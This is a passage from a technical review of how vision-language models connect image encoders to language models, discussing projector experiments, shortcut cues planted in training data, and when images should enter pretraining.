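| 32 learned queries | 32 | 26.3 | 33.7 | 17.7 | 59.3 |
| 64 learned queries | 64 | 19.4 | 31.6 | 17.2 | 62.0 |
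| SAVERA | 576 | 56.2 | 9.1 | 36.1 | 82.9 |

Two connectors with learned queries, modelled on BLIP-2 but without its first training stage, rank near the bottom for captioning and last on COCO-QA. Doubling the number of queries made the captions worse, so limited capacity cannot be the whole problem. The two-layer projector did far better with the same two networks and captions. This is consistent with what Jian, Liu and colleagues suspect, that learned queries are hard to train with a caption loss.

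All these scores are low, though. The perceiver resampler that Xiao and colleagues trained wrote far better captions, so the query-based connectors here don't show how well that type can perform. The connectors also rank differently from test to test. The projector on merged patches wrote the best captions of the simple connectors but did worst on POPE, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

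SAVERA's own connector trains in two steps. The first converts image features and text into a common code in which few entries are active, and maps the image's code to vectors for the language model. Besides the caption loss, it uses losses for reconstructing its inputs and for matching pictures with captions. In simplified form, the loss for matching whole pictures is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\,\log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_{ij}(s\, b_i \cdot t_j + \beta)}\right),$$

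where $b_i$ summarises the connector's output for picture $i$, $t_j$ summarises caption $j$, $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, and $s$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. As with BLIP-2's contrastive loss, a fixed prompt does badly here. A second loss matches the activity of individual entries in the code across many examples.

Turning off the matching losses and keeping everything else the same, including the training budget, tests Li and colleagues' argument more directly than removing a whole stage.

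| Matching losses | CIDEr | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 17.9 |
| Individual entries only | 47.8 | 16.3 |
| Whole pictures only | 48.5 | 15.5 |
| Both | 50.1 | 13.7 |

Matching helped, but the connector still reached 92% of the caption score without it. The reconstruction losses stayed on in every run, so even the run in the first row did not use the text-generation loss alone.

The connector made some visual detail harder to recover. Small networks trained to judge spatial relations were right 76.1% of the time using DINOv2's features and 65.5% using the connector's output, the largest drop among five tests. Captions seldom depend on exact positions, which may explain the drop. SAVERA's second step adds back the original features, with a correction that also depends on the question, and raises the caption score from 50.1 to 56.2.

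The paper then reports the effect of disturbing these original features in selected patches. When the disturbed patches covered a particular object, the share of answers mentioning that object fell from 65.2% to 45.2%. Disturbing the same number of background patches lowered it only to 63.4%. This evidence links a word in the output to a place in the picture, which removing a whole image cannot do. However, the test disturbed only the path added in the second step and left the vectors from the first step intact.

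### A small projector between large models

Lee and colleagues used a small projector to connect the image encoder of Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2 and several other frozen language models. They first trained the projector on two passes through 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources, computing the loss only on the replies. Another model, Kimi-K3, generated the questions and answers. They then trained the projector with a shorter round of reinforcement learning.

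MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, and BLINK tests perception, for example by asking which of two points is closer to the camera.

| Test | Guessing | GLM-5.2, no image | GLM-5.2, image | Nemotron-3-Ultra, no image | Nemotron-3-Ultra, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

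Without the pictures, the language models do no better than guessing on BLINK, so background knowledge cannot account for the gain on single images. GLM-5.2 improved by 24.4 points on spatial relations and 20.2 on relative depth, but its score fell by 14.1 points on judging which of two surfaces is darker. Lee and colleagues think its reasoning led it away from the right answer on that task.

The result for several images is harder to interpret because GLM-5.2 gave no readable answer in 44.5% of cases, and the scoring program picked an answer at random for those. If those picks were right at the average guessing rate, the model was right on about 42% of the rest, which is still a small gain. Each training conversation had only one image, and this apparently wasn't enough to teach the model to compare images.

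Lee and colleagues trained the GLM-5.2 projector further on 1,000 examples of one task at a time, then tested it with each question's images combined into a single picture. Accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% at finding the same point in two views, and from 57.8% to 84.4% at judging visual similarity. The encoder must already have had the information needed for these tasks, and the projector had the capacity to pass it on. The training still used a text-generation loss, but on these tasks the text alone gives little help in answering. Scores on the other tasks mostly rose by a few points, so the projector may also have learned something about the form of the questions.

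Adding heavy noise to an image is a better control than leaving the image out, because the projector still supplies vectors. Lee and colleagues did this in a related experiment with GLM-5.3 and a projector trained the same way. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro was 62.9% with images and 41.9% without. When they added so much noise that little can have remained visible, accuracy was 41.3% on the 1,550 questions they kept for this test. Nearly all of the 21-point gain from images therefore seems to depend on a legible picture. However, vectors from pure noise may also fail to work as a prompt, so a test with unrelated photographs would have been useful.

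Turning the pictures grey did no harm (63.8%). A connector could thus lose the colour of every banana and still do well on MMMU-Pro.

### The plateau and the sudden drop

With Qwen3 language models of 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the training loss fell quickly, drifted from about 0.95 to 0.80 over hundreds of steps, and then dropped sharply. In one 14B run, it fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps and finally settled at 0.16. The runs with GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra show no such plateau, but their training set-ups differed, and the GLM-5.2 log is short.

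Lee and colleagues compare the drop to grokking, in which a network suddenly does well on new examples long after it has fitted the training data. Here, though, the training loss itself drops. In the 14B run with the standard set-up, the drop began at step 647 of the 1,024 in the first pass through the data, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain it.

They also varied how the image vectors attend to one another and their position in the input. All four versions reached a similar plateau and left it at steps 647, 765, 895 and 1,230. Their final scores on MMMU-Pro were within about a point of each other, so a longer plateau took more training time but had little effect on accuracy.

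To test whether the projector had been ignoring the image before the loss dropped, Lee and colleagues took checkpoints from the plateau and measured their loss on 16 examples. It was between 0.84 and 0.91 with the image and 4.01 without it. They conclude that the model was already using the image, and that the loss dropped when the projector's vectors took a form that the language model could interpret better.

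The figures do not establish this, because removing the image also removes any fixed prompt. A loss of 4.01 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.02 for each correct token. A 14B model normally predicts fluent prose much better than that, even without the facts, so the input probably had a problem besides the missing visual information. One possible cause is that every training reply opens with an empty reasoning block, to which a model that normally reasons first would assign a low probability. If that block adds 12 units of loss to a 40-token reply, it raises the average by 0.3. The length and style of Kimi-K3's answers could raise it further.

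The plateau might therefore be the stretch in which the projector has learned a fixed prompt and little else. The loss there would then be close to the lowest possible from the questions alone, which would also explain why all four versions plateaued at about the same loss. The theory of learning order predicts this pattern. But this projector did not start from random weights, so it may well have conveyed something about the image from the first step.

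An image swap on the same checkpoints, with more than 16 examples, could decide between the two accounts.

### A projector that switched off reasoning

The same training also taught the projector to discourage reasoning. Afterwards, the Qwen3 models often answered immediately, even with their reasoning mode switched on. Every training reply had an empty reasoning block, so vectors that discourage reasoning lower the loss on every example, whatever the image shows.

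Reinforcement learning undid this. The training set was 16,384 competition-style mathematics problems, each turned into an image, with a text prompt that only asked the model to solve the problem in the image. Half the reward was for a correct answer, a quarter for the right format and a quarter for a non-empty reasoning block. The table gives accuracy before and after this training, with reasoning mode on.

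| Qwen3 model | Replies with reasoning before (MMMU-Pro) | MMMU-Pro before | MMMU-Pro after | BLINK, one image, before | BLINK, one image, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 19% | 26.5 | 31.9 | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| 8B | 26% | 35.6 | 41.3 | 49.6 | 47.0 |
| 14B | 81% | 44.5 | 45.3 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| 32B | 62% | 44.4 | 43.4 | 49.9 | 52.6 |

The scores give little evidence that the projector conveys more of the picture after training on these problems, even though solving them requires reading the image. MMMU-Pro scores improved clearly only for the two small models, which had lost most of their reasoning ability. Perception scores changed little, with some rising and others falling. Lee and colleagues likewise attribute the benefit mainly to the recovery of reasoning.

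After the first round of training, turning on reasoning mode alone raised the 14B system's MMMU-Pro score from 33.2% to 44.5%. A connector's side effects on the language model can therefore be mistaken for a loss of vision, one of the possibilities that BLIP-2's ablation left open.

Lee and colleagues compare behaviour taught through a projector to an instruction in the prompt, which a stronger instruction can override. They did not test whether an unrelated picture suppresses reasoning just as well, though this seems very likely given the training data.

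### What the language model reads in the vectors

Benchmark scores don't show whether the projector's outputs already represent recognisable objects or only raw features that the language model's layers turn into objects. Lee and colleagues examined this in GLM-5.2 with two ways of reading $h_\ell$, the vector at an image position in layer $\ell$.

The logit lens scores a word $w$ by $u_w \cdot h_\ell$, where $u_w$ is the vector that the last layer uses to score that word. It treats every layer as if it were the last. The Jacobian lens instead uses

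$$v_{w,\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial (u_w \cdot h_{\text{final}})}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

the average effect that a small change in layer $\ell$ has on the word's final score, and it computes $v_{w,\ell} \cdot h_\ell$. This allows, approximately, for what the remaining layers do.

On a photograph of a dog on grass, the logit lens gave "grass" for the dog's patches until the middle layers, while the Jacobian lens gave "dog" from layer 12 of 78. In a test on six dog and six cat pictures, the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats from the first layer. A simple classifier on the projector's output separated object patches from background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's layers raised this score by at most 0.03. Neither a fixed prompt nor a label for the general scene could produce this separation, because the vectors differ between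 places in one picture.

Lee and colleagues also changed the vectors. They added the "cat" direction at the positions covering a dog and asked GLM-5.2 what the picture showed. At a moderate strength, "cat" overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials, while random and other comparison directions had this effect at most once. Adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question never did. The model still gave the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 trials. Its answer therefore depends on what the vectors at those positions represent.

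With the Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens detected objects only weakly, and the same intervention changed at most one answer in 12. These models still named the animals correctly, so a weak result with this method is poor evidence that a model ignores its images. Lee and colleagues do not attribute the difference to size, because the models also differ in family and reinforcement learning. The lens is also of limited use for studying the plateau, which appeared only in the Qwen3 runs. In addition, the readings come from finished models, and a projector that conveys objects at the end of training may not have done so at step 500.

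### Alignment inherited through the starting weights

These results might seem to refute Li and colleagues, since a text-generation loss was enough to connect two frozen networks. But the projector had a head start. Kimi K2.6 already had a projector for this encoder, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to each new language model. They took the 95,369 tokens that the old and new models share and fitted a matrix $W$ and a constant $c$ that turn the old model's word embeddings into the new model's as closely as possible. The new projector then starts as

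$$P_{\text{start}}(v) = W\,P_{\text{old}}(v) + c.$$

For Qwen3 the fit was poor and left 77 to 89% of the embeddings' squared length unexplained. Even a rough fit, though, will mostly give different vectors to patches that the old projector distinguished. Lee and colleagues' system thus built on earlier alignment with another language model, carried over through $P_{\text{old}}$, whereas the cross-attention layers in BLIP-2's single-stage Q-Former started from random weights. All the Qwen3 runs started from such a fit, so they do not show how a random projector would have performed.

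*SAVERA*'s simple projectors test the claim better, because DINOv2 had never been trained on text and the only training data were captions. The two-layer projector still learned from captions to use its images, as EVLGen and the perceiver resampler did.

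## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the data

BLIP-2's ablation and the projector comparisons don't show whether a connector with low scores learned a shortcut or trained badly. Experimenters can tell the two apart by planting a shortcut in the training data. They add a cue that is irrelevant to the task, such as a number printed on the image, and always pair it with the right answer. They then test the model with the cue removed or paired with a wrong answer.

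*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines such a test for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. In training, task A always comes with one irrelevant visual cue and task B with another. At test time, each task comes with the other's cue, and the shortcut rate is the share of all these crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training. Suppose the robot carries out the instruction in 20% of crossed trials and follows the cue in 70%. The other 10% are different failures, which could not be distinguished from the shortcut by a fall in accuracy alone.

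### A number on every picture

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) planted numbers in Flickr30k and COCO, two collections of photographs with five captions per photograph. They gave every photograph its own six-digit number, unrelated to the scene, then laid it across the top of the picture in handwritten digits and added the same digits to the end of its captions.

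They used a contrastive loss on these pairs to fine-tune CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million pairs, and to train VSE++, a smaller and older model, from scratch. Each model then had to find the right caption for a picture and the right picture for a caption. The score is the sum of six percentages, which measure how often a right match ranks in the top 1, 5 and 10 in each direction. A perfect score is 600.

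| Model and data | No numbers in training | Numbers in training and test | Numbers in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 600 | 436.2 |
| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 600 | 149.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 600 | 3.4 |
| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 600 | 0.7 |

Without the numbers, VSE++ did no better than guessing, which would score about 3 on Flickr30k and 0.6 on COCO. It had learned nothing useful except how to match digits. CLIP kept some of its earlier knowledge but scored lower than before fine-tuning, so good pretraining gave only partial protection. The damage was much greater on COCO, perhaps because COCO has about four times as many pictures, so the same five passes meant more training.

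To test whether the digits did harm just by cluttering the input, Bleeker and colleagues put numbers only on the pictures or only in the captions, where they cannot help with matching. CLIP's scores did not drop, and VSE++ lost a little only when the numbers were in the captions. They also varied how many different numbers they used. A single constant number made no difference to CLIP, but the more different numbers they used, the worse both models did when tested without them.

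These tests remove the digits, so they show how well the models perform using the scene alone. They don't test which caption CLIP would rank higher if the scene matched one and the digits matched another.

### Why any distinguishing feature will do

A contrastive loss depends only on how well the model tells the pairs in a batch apart, so a planted number can lower it, just as a coarse scene type could for BLIP-2. In a batch of 128, numbers with eight equally common values can reduce the loss from 4.85 to about 2.8. With 128 possible values, a few pairs will still share a number by chance, and the loss can fall to about 0.6. If every pair has its own number, the digits alone can bring the loss close to zero, which leaves little error to train the encoders on content such as boats, beaches or bananas.

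The incentive can exist without a planted number. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, studied chest X-rays, where a sentence such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) is true of many patients. Suppose $m$ of the texts in a batch are true of picture $i$, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability the model gives to text $j$. Let $e_{ij}$ be 1 for the text that came with the picture and 0 for the rest, and let $q_{ij}$ be $1/m$ for each true text and 0 for the rest. Gradient descent then pushes the similarity score $s_{ij}$ by

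$$-\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = e_{ij} - p_{ij} = (q_{ij} - p_{ij}) + (e_{ij} - q_{ij}).$$

The bracket with $p_{ij}$ pushes the model to score all true texts equally and becomes zero once it does, at which point the loss is $\ln m$. The other bracket is constant. With four true texts, it pushes the paired text's score up by 0.75 and each of the other three down by 0.25, although all four describe the picture correctly. The model can separate the paired text from the others in this way only by using a feature unrelated to the meaning, such as a habit of wording in the report or a marker at the edge of the X-ray.

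To test this account, Gao and colleagues built an artificial dataset with no medical content, in which they planted the same overlap between texts rather than a particular cue. Each picture shows two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder, and the texts state their colours, sizes and materials. Test performance rose and then fell while the training loss kept falling, and it peaked when the training loss was close to the value predicted from $\ln m$.

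The same rise and fall occurred on real X-rays. At the peak, the place that best matched the text "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) was in the right region in 39.4% of images. By the end of training, this figure fell to 21.3%, and the heat maps shifted from the heart towards markers and medical devices. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data with the same network showed no late decline, which is evidence against simple overfitting. When Gao and colleagues changed the loss to count every compatible report as a correct match, the decline largely disappeared.

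Large batches caused a different failure. With 1,024 pairs per batch, the X-ray model learned almost nothing and its loss stayed near $\ln 1024$. Gao and colleagues show that, at the start of training, the part of the gradient that moves the model towards meaning becomes a smaller share of the whole as the batch grows. If a quarter of the texts fit each picture, that part makes up about 2.4% of the squared gradient with 128 pairs and 0.3% with 1,024. A contrastive stage can therefore also fail because of poor optimisation, without a shortcut. Gao and colleagues expect neither problem to be severe with ordinary web captions, which seldom fit more than one picture in a batch.

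### What a representation stage lets through

BLIP-2's contrastive and matching losses don't reward a fixed prompt, but a model could reduce both by using an identifier shared by the image and its caption. Hard negatives would not prevent this, because even two beach photos that look almost the same would have different identifiers. In web data, the identifier could be a picture agency's watermark paired with the agency's name in the caption. A connector that relied on watermarks would pass an image-swap test but still be unable to tell a green banana from a yellow one.

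A loss that requires the caption's content should make the model rely less on such a shortcut. Bleeker and colleagues tried one such loss, latent target decoding, which trains the model to use its caption vector to reconstruct the vector that a separate sentence encoder produces for the same caption. A caption vector that contains only digits is a poor basis for this reconstruction. They also tried implicit feature modification, which lowers the similarity score of the true pair and raises those of the wrong pairs during training, so that the features the model already uses are no longer enough to tell them apart. All the scores below come from models trained with numbers and tested without them. The two methods have separate baselines because the paper ran the baseline again for each.

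| Model and data | Contrastive loss | With latent target decoding | Contrastive loss, repeated | With implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 436.2 | 463.6 | 436.7 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, COCO | 149.4 | 223.4 | 159.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 3.4 | 274.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, COCO | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Latent target decoding recovered about two thirds of the performance VSE++ had lost on Flickr30k, but only a fifth to a quarter for the other three combinations of model and dataset. Implicit feature modification recovered about half of what CLIP had lost on Flickr30k and a quarter on COCO, but did not help VSE++, possibly because it can only shift a model towards features the model already has. CLIP had learned other features in pretraining, whereas VSE++ had only learned to use the digits.

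The text-generation loss in BLIP-2's representation stage should help for a similar reason, since it applies to every word of the caption, not just the part that identifies the pair. A model can lower this loss using text alone, and can lower the contrastive loss using a shared identifier, so each loss compensates for a weakness in the other. BLIP-2 also trained on rewritten captions for its web images, and a captioning model is unlikely to include an agency's name unless the image shows it. Bleeker and colleagues tested only models trained with a contrastive loss, so their results do not show how well combining the two losses would keep a model from relying on a planted number.

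### A text shortcut that image training removed

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, studied a shortcut that comes from the layout of the text rather than from an added label. Their task lists some coloured shapes, assigns an item to each shape, and then names a colour. For example, if the shapes are a red circle and a green triangle, and the circle is assigned item A and the triangle item B, the answer to "red" is item A. The pairings are random, so a language prior doesn't help.

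A small transformer trained from scratch on written lists of up to eight shapes answered perfectly on new lists of that length but got only 37.2% right on longer ones. Tests of its internal workings showed that it matched colors with shapes by their position in the list. If red was in the third pair, for example, it selected the item whose shape was also in the third pair, without ever linking "red" to "circle".

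Buzeta and colleagues call this a positional shortcut, though it fits the usual definition only loosely, because position still identifies the right item in a longer list. The network fails on longer lists because it was not trained on positions beyond the eighth.

The network then went through several more training stages. In noise training, 100 filler tokens separated each pair from the next, which gave the network practice with higher position numbers. In a feature-grounding stage, still in text, it had to name the shape that went with a colour or the colour that went with a shape. In the image stage, a picture of the shapes replaced the written list. The image encoder was frozen, while a three-layer projector and the transformer trained on both tasks. Training then returned to text, though a fifth of the examples still used pictures at first. Every stage used eight shapes or fewer.

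| Training | Accuracy on longer written lists |
|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% |
| Text, then noise | 57.5% |
| Text, noise, feature grounding, images, text again | 69.5% |
| The same, then noise again | 83.6% |

The paper's main comparison is between accuracies of 37.2% and 69.5%, but according to its appendix, the image-trained network had also been through noise training. The fairer baseline is 57.5%, which reduces the gap to 12 points. The two accuracies have standard errors of 6.8 and 3.3 points, so they alone are weak evidence for an effect of images. The gap is 26 points when both networks end with noise training, but by then the image-trained network has had two rounds of noise training and more practice on text. None of the four networks isolates the effect of the feature-grounding stage either.

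Three kinds of test on written lists give stronger evidence for a change of mechanism. One was an interchange intervention, in which Buzeta and colleagues made pairs of lists where a positional rule and a content-based rule would give different answers. They copied the network's internal vectors from its run on one list into its run on the other, one layer at a time, and checked which answer it gave. The text-only network followed position almost exclusively and still mostly did so after noise training, while the image-trained networks followed content.

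They also blocked attention between chosen kinds of words. In the text-only network, blocking any link between colour words and shape words had little effect. After image training, accuracy depended on attention from the shape word to the colour word beside it. Consistent with this, simple classifiers trained on the vectors could identify a shape's colour from the shape word's position only in the image-trained networks. The pattern held for all four random starts and for three image encoders.

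Buzeta and colleagues attribute the change to shapes being able to appear anywhere in a picture, so a shape's position in the sequence of image vectors does not help predict the answer. This is plausible, but feature grounding also rewards a direct link between colour and shape. Internal tests on a network whose training stopped after feature grounding would show whether the change began before training on pictures.

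Released models showed similar differences. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0% of questions on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B, and its ratio of content-based to positional signals was 2.46, compared with 1.82. Qwen3-VL was trained on images, but it also had a training stage with longer inputs, which could by itself improve retrieval from long texts.

The controlled experiment shows that a text-generation loss can counteract a text shortcut when the answer cannot be found in the text. The image stage updated the transformer's own weights, so the result concerns how images can change a language model. It does not show what a projector would learn if the language model were frozen.

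### Planted cues in generative models

In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a text cue while training Qwen2.5-VL to rate the quality of photographs, using reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with human ratings. When the cue correlated with the ratings, the model learned to use it, which improved its scores even if the text's meaning had no connection with quality. The same text had no such effect when it was unrelated to the ratings. Like the numbers that Bleeker and colleagues put on one side only, this control shows that the effect came from the correlation and not from the mere presence of extra text. The training started from a finished vision-language model, so the result shows that a late stage can add a shortcut, whatever the earlier stages taught.

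*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) varied the training stages, but it controlled the variety of the data and planted no misleading cue. It trained a transformer on one artificial modality, added another through a projector, and then trained the two together. The task was to learn new classes from examples in the prompt. After pretraining on 8,192 classes in the original modality, 256 classes in the added one were enough for comparable performance. Without the pretraining stage, the asymmetry reversed, and performance depended more on the variety of the added modality. The order of training, and not just the inputs themselves, can therefore affect which input matters more. The linear model with a fixed text predictor also suggests this.

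None of these experiments combines a planted cue with a change of training stage in a generative vision-language model. To test the shortcut explanation for BLIP-2, one could start each caption with an added word that correctly indicates the picture's main colour in 90% of the training examples. One Q-Former would be trained with the representation stage and another without it, both connected to the same frozen language model. Pairing each word with every colour at test time would then show whether each model relied on the picture or the added word.

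### How common such cues are in natural data

Experiments with planted cues can prove that a loss permits a shortcut and that a particular network learns it when it is available, but they can't show how often shortcuts occur in ordinary data. Bleeker and colleagues put numbers on every picture that were easy to read and never wrong, while a watermark appears on only some pictures and may go with several different captions. Their runs with fewer distinct numbers suggest that a less informative cue does less damage. They also note that they tested only two models, one loss and two datasets.

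Natural cues do affect finished models. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 and object detectors to search for visual shortcuts, things that tend to appear alongside an object, like the grass around a cow. Removing these cues from images made multimodal models worse at recognising the object. When the object was absent, the cues could make models more than ten times as likely to report it.

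A model's own explanations are an unreliable way to find more shortcuts. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) examined the written reasoning of vision-language models on pictures with known correlations. When classifying birds as water or land birds, the models often acknowledged relying on the background. When judging whether a celebrity had blond hair, which is more common among the women in that dataset, none acknowledged using gender, though many mentioned it. Object detectors can also miss shortcuts. They can find a lamp or a tree, but probably not a style of photography that reveals which website a picture came from.

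## When images enter training

Most vision-language models start from a language model that has finished training on text, so they have a strong language prior before training on images begins. Developers can also add images earlier, while the language model is still being trained. If a strong prior leads models to neglect images, adding images earlier should make models use them more. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, reports several experiments on this.

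Most of the experiments use a transformer with 2.3 billion parameters that can describe and generate images. A frozen encoder converts each image into 256 vectors. Text and image tokens share attention layers but have separate feed-forward layers, which process each token independently. The researchers pretrained each model on web text and captioned stock photographs, then trained it for one pass on a large set of instruction examples. They tested it on four groups of visual benchmarks. The general group covers everyday perception, the knowledge group covers science and mathematics questions with pictures, the OCR group covers reading text and charts, and the "vision-centric" group covers skills such as counting and judging depth.

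### A later start within a fixed budget

In the first experiment, every model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The first 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion were text only. The rest were half text and half images, with the images split evenly between captioning and generation.

A longer text phase improved language scores at first, but the gains had almost stopped by 600 billion tokens. The later image training began, the lower the scores on the general, OCR and vision-centric benchmark groups, with a steep and steady decline. Every measure of image generation fell too. The plot's caption reports a decline on all visual benchmarks, but the paper's discussion does not list the knowledge group among those that fell.

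The models that added images later also trained on fewer image tokens. After 800 billion tokens of text, 200 billion tokens of training remained, of which 100 billion were image tokens. A model that used images from the start trained on 500 billion image tokens. The decline could therefore come from the delay, the smaller amount of image data, or both.

Another experiment in the paper helps to separate them. The researchers trained models with images from the start and varied the share of text from 10% to 90%, again with 1 trillion tokens in total. Five of these runs match the five runs above in their total text, captioning and generation tokens. The table gives their scores, and its left column gives the length of the text-only phase in the matching run.

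| Text-only phase in the matching run | Image tokens in both | General | Knowledge | OCR | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 billion | 47.2 | 30.9 | 25.4 | 44.6 | 37.0 |
| 200 billion | 400 billion | 44.6 | 33.0 | 24.8 | 43.9 | 36.6 |
| 400 billion | 300 billion | 48.1 | 32.3 | 25.2 | 46.6 | 38.1 |
| 600 billion | 200 billion | 45.9 | 32.8 | 24.0 | 45.2 | 37.0 |
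| 800 billion | 100 billion | 43.7 | 31.8 | 21.4 | 46.3 | 35.8 |

With images present throughout, cutting the image tokens to a fifth lowered the average by only 1.2 points. OCR lost 4 points, so the amount of data probably matters there. The vision-centric score rose slightly, whereas it fell steadily in the delayed runs, so fewer image tokens are unlikely to explain the whole decline in those runs. The size of the remaining effect is uncertain because the paper shows the delayed runs only in a plot and each setting had a single run. Neighbouring rows in the table also differ by up to 3.5 points on the general group without any clear trend.

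The learning rate is another possible cause. It falls over the course of training, and the paper does not report whether it was reset when images were introduced. If it was not, the models that received images later learned from them in much smaller steps.

### The same comparison in a larger model

The researchers then compared two models trained on 2 trillion tokens, each with 13.5 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion of them active per token. One model trained on images from the start and the other only after 60% of training. To keep the total number of image tokens equal, the researchers packed them more densely into the last 40% of the second model's training.

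| Test | Images from the start | Images after 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Language accuracy | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| General | 51.5 | 49.9 |
| Knowledge | 38.9 | 37.0 |
| OCR | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Vision-centric | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Visual average | 41.4 | 40.7 |

The model that started on images early scored less than a point higher on average. The late model was better at OCR and marginally better on GenEval, a test of whether generated pictures match their prompts (0.471 to 0.467). With the amount of image data equal, starting early seems to give only a small advantage.

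Even this small gap may not be due to timing. Delaying images improved language scores in the smaller models but lowered them here. Half of the 2 trillion training tokens were image tokens, but the last 40% of the run would normally hold only 800 billion tokens. The researchers must therefore have enlarged that phase or filled it almost entirely with images. A final phase with little text could weaken the model's language ability, which would also lower its scores on visual questions.

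### One kind of data at a time

In a second experiment with the smaller model, the researchers split the trillion tokens into three stages: text, captioning and image generation. They tried all six orders and compared the resulting models with one trained on all three kinds of data together. No order matched joint training on the visual tasks. They repeated each order with replay, in which 12.5% of the data was of kinds the model had already trained on. Replay helped a little, but the scores stayed far below those of joint training.

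The orders that began with images also fell short, so a strong language prior can't be the only obstacle. Forgetting is the obvious other candidate. A model that ends with text sees no images in its last 500 billion tokens, while a model that ends with captioning has recent practice with images but may have lost some of the language it needs to answer questions. The experiment is good evidence for mixing the data when all stages update the same weights, but weak evidence about shortcuts.

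### Vision laziness

In the third experiment, every model received the same amount of image training. The researchers took language models after 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800 billion tokens of text and trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half text and half images. They ran the experiment once with captioning and once with image generation. The feed-forward layers for image tokens started from random weights in every run, so differences in those layers cannot be left over from the text phase.

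They took four measurements inside the models.

| Measure | What the researchers recorded | How they interpret a low value |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during training | Size of the image feed-forward layers' output, averaged over 100,000 steps | The image layers contribute less |
| Marker embeddings | Length of the embedding vectors for the two special tokens that mark where an image begins and ends | The language side has adapted less to images |
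| Activations during use | Size of the same layers' output while the trained model writes a caption or generates a picture | The image layers do less computation |
| Attention | In captioning, the share of attention from text tokens that goes to image patches; in generation, the share from image patches that goes to other patches | The model draws less on the image |

For the activations during use, they divide the output's length by the square root of its number of values, so that outputs of different sizes are comparable.

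All four values fell as the text phase grew longer. The drop in attention was largest in the middle and later layers. The paper calls this pattern "vision laziness" and suggests that a stronger language model uses its knowledge of language to "shortcut" visual problems.

The results show that the models' internal activity changed, but they don't show that the captions depended less on the image. The paper reports no benchmark scores for these runs and no image-swap control. Each measure could also fall for reasons unrelated to grounding.

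A layer's influence depends on the size of its output relative to the vector it is added to. A feed-forward layer adds its output $u$ to a running vector $h$, and the next layer rescales the sum $h + u$ to a standard size before using it. If $h$ has length 10 and $u$ has length 5, the layer has the same influence as it would with lengths of 6 and 3 in the same directions. The shared attention layers may also handle more of the computation after long text training, which would leave less for the new layers.

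Weight decay could explain part of the result for the marker embeddings. It multiplies each weight by a number slightly below one at every training step. The markers do not occur in plain text, so little else changes their embeddings during a text-only phase. If decay applies to embeddings, the researchers' weight decay of 0.1 and an assumed learning rate of 0.0001 would shrink an unused embedding to 37% of its length over 200 billion tokens and to 2% over 800 billion. Image training would then restore some of the length, but models that began it later would start with shorter embeddings.

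A model's average attention to an image can fall even as it uses the image better. Suppose only two words in a ten-word caption, "green" and "banana", depend on the image. A weak language model might place 30% of its attention on the image for every word. A better one might place 60% there for those two words and 5% for the other eight, which it can mostly predict from the earlier words. Its average is only 16%, although it attends more to the image for the words that depend on it. Attending to an image vector also doesn't always mean using the image, since Fan and colleagues found that many such vectors carry no image-specific content.

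The paper describes the four measurements as independent, but they come from the same sets of checkpoints, so one change in training could affect them all. Swapping the images given to those checkpoints would test more directly whether long text training weakens grounding. If it does, the difference in caption loss between the right picture and a wrong one should shrink as the text phase gets longer.

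### Lasting harm from an early deficit

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* used a measure closer to an image swap. For each unit in a network with inputs $A$ and $B$, let $V_A$ be the variance of the unit's output when $A$ changes and $B$ stays fixed, and let $V_B$ be the reverse. The relative source variance is

$$\mathrm{RSV} = \frac{V_A - V_B}{V_A + V_B}.$$

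A value of 1 means the unit responds only to $A$, −1 means it responds only to $B$, and 0 means it responds equally to both.

In one experiment, a network classified small photographs from their left and right halves, which it processed through separate paths. The researchers blurred the right half at the start of training, then trained for 180 more passes through the data with both halves clear. If the blur had lasted long enough, the units in the final layer still responded only to the left half. Although the network depended little on the right half, its accuracy fell only modestly, because one half of a photograph is often enough to identify the object.

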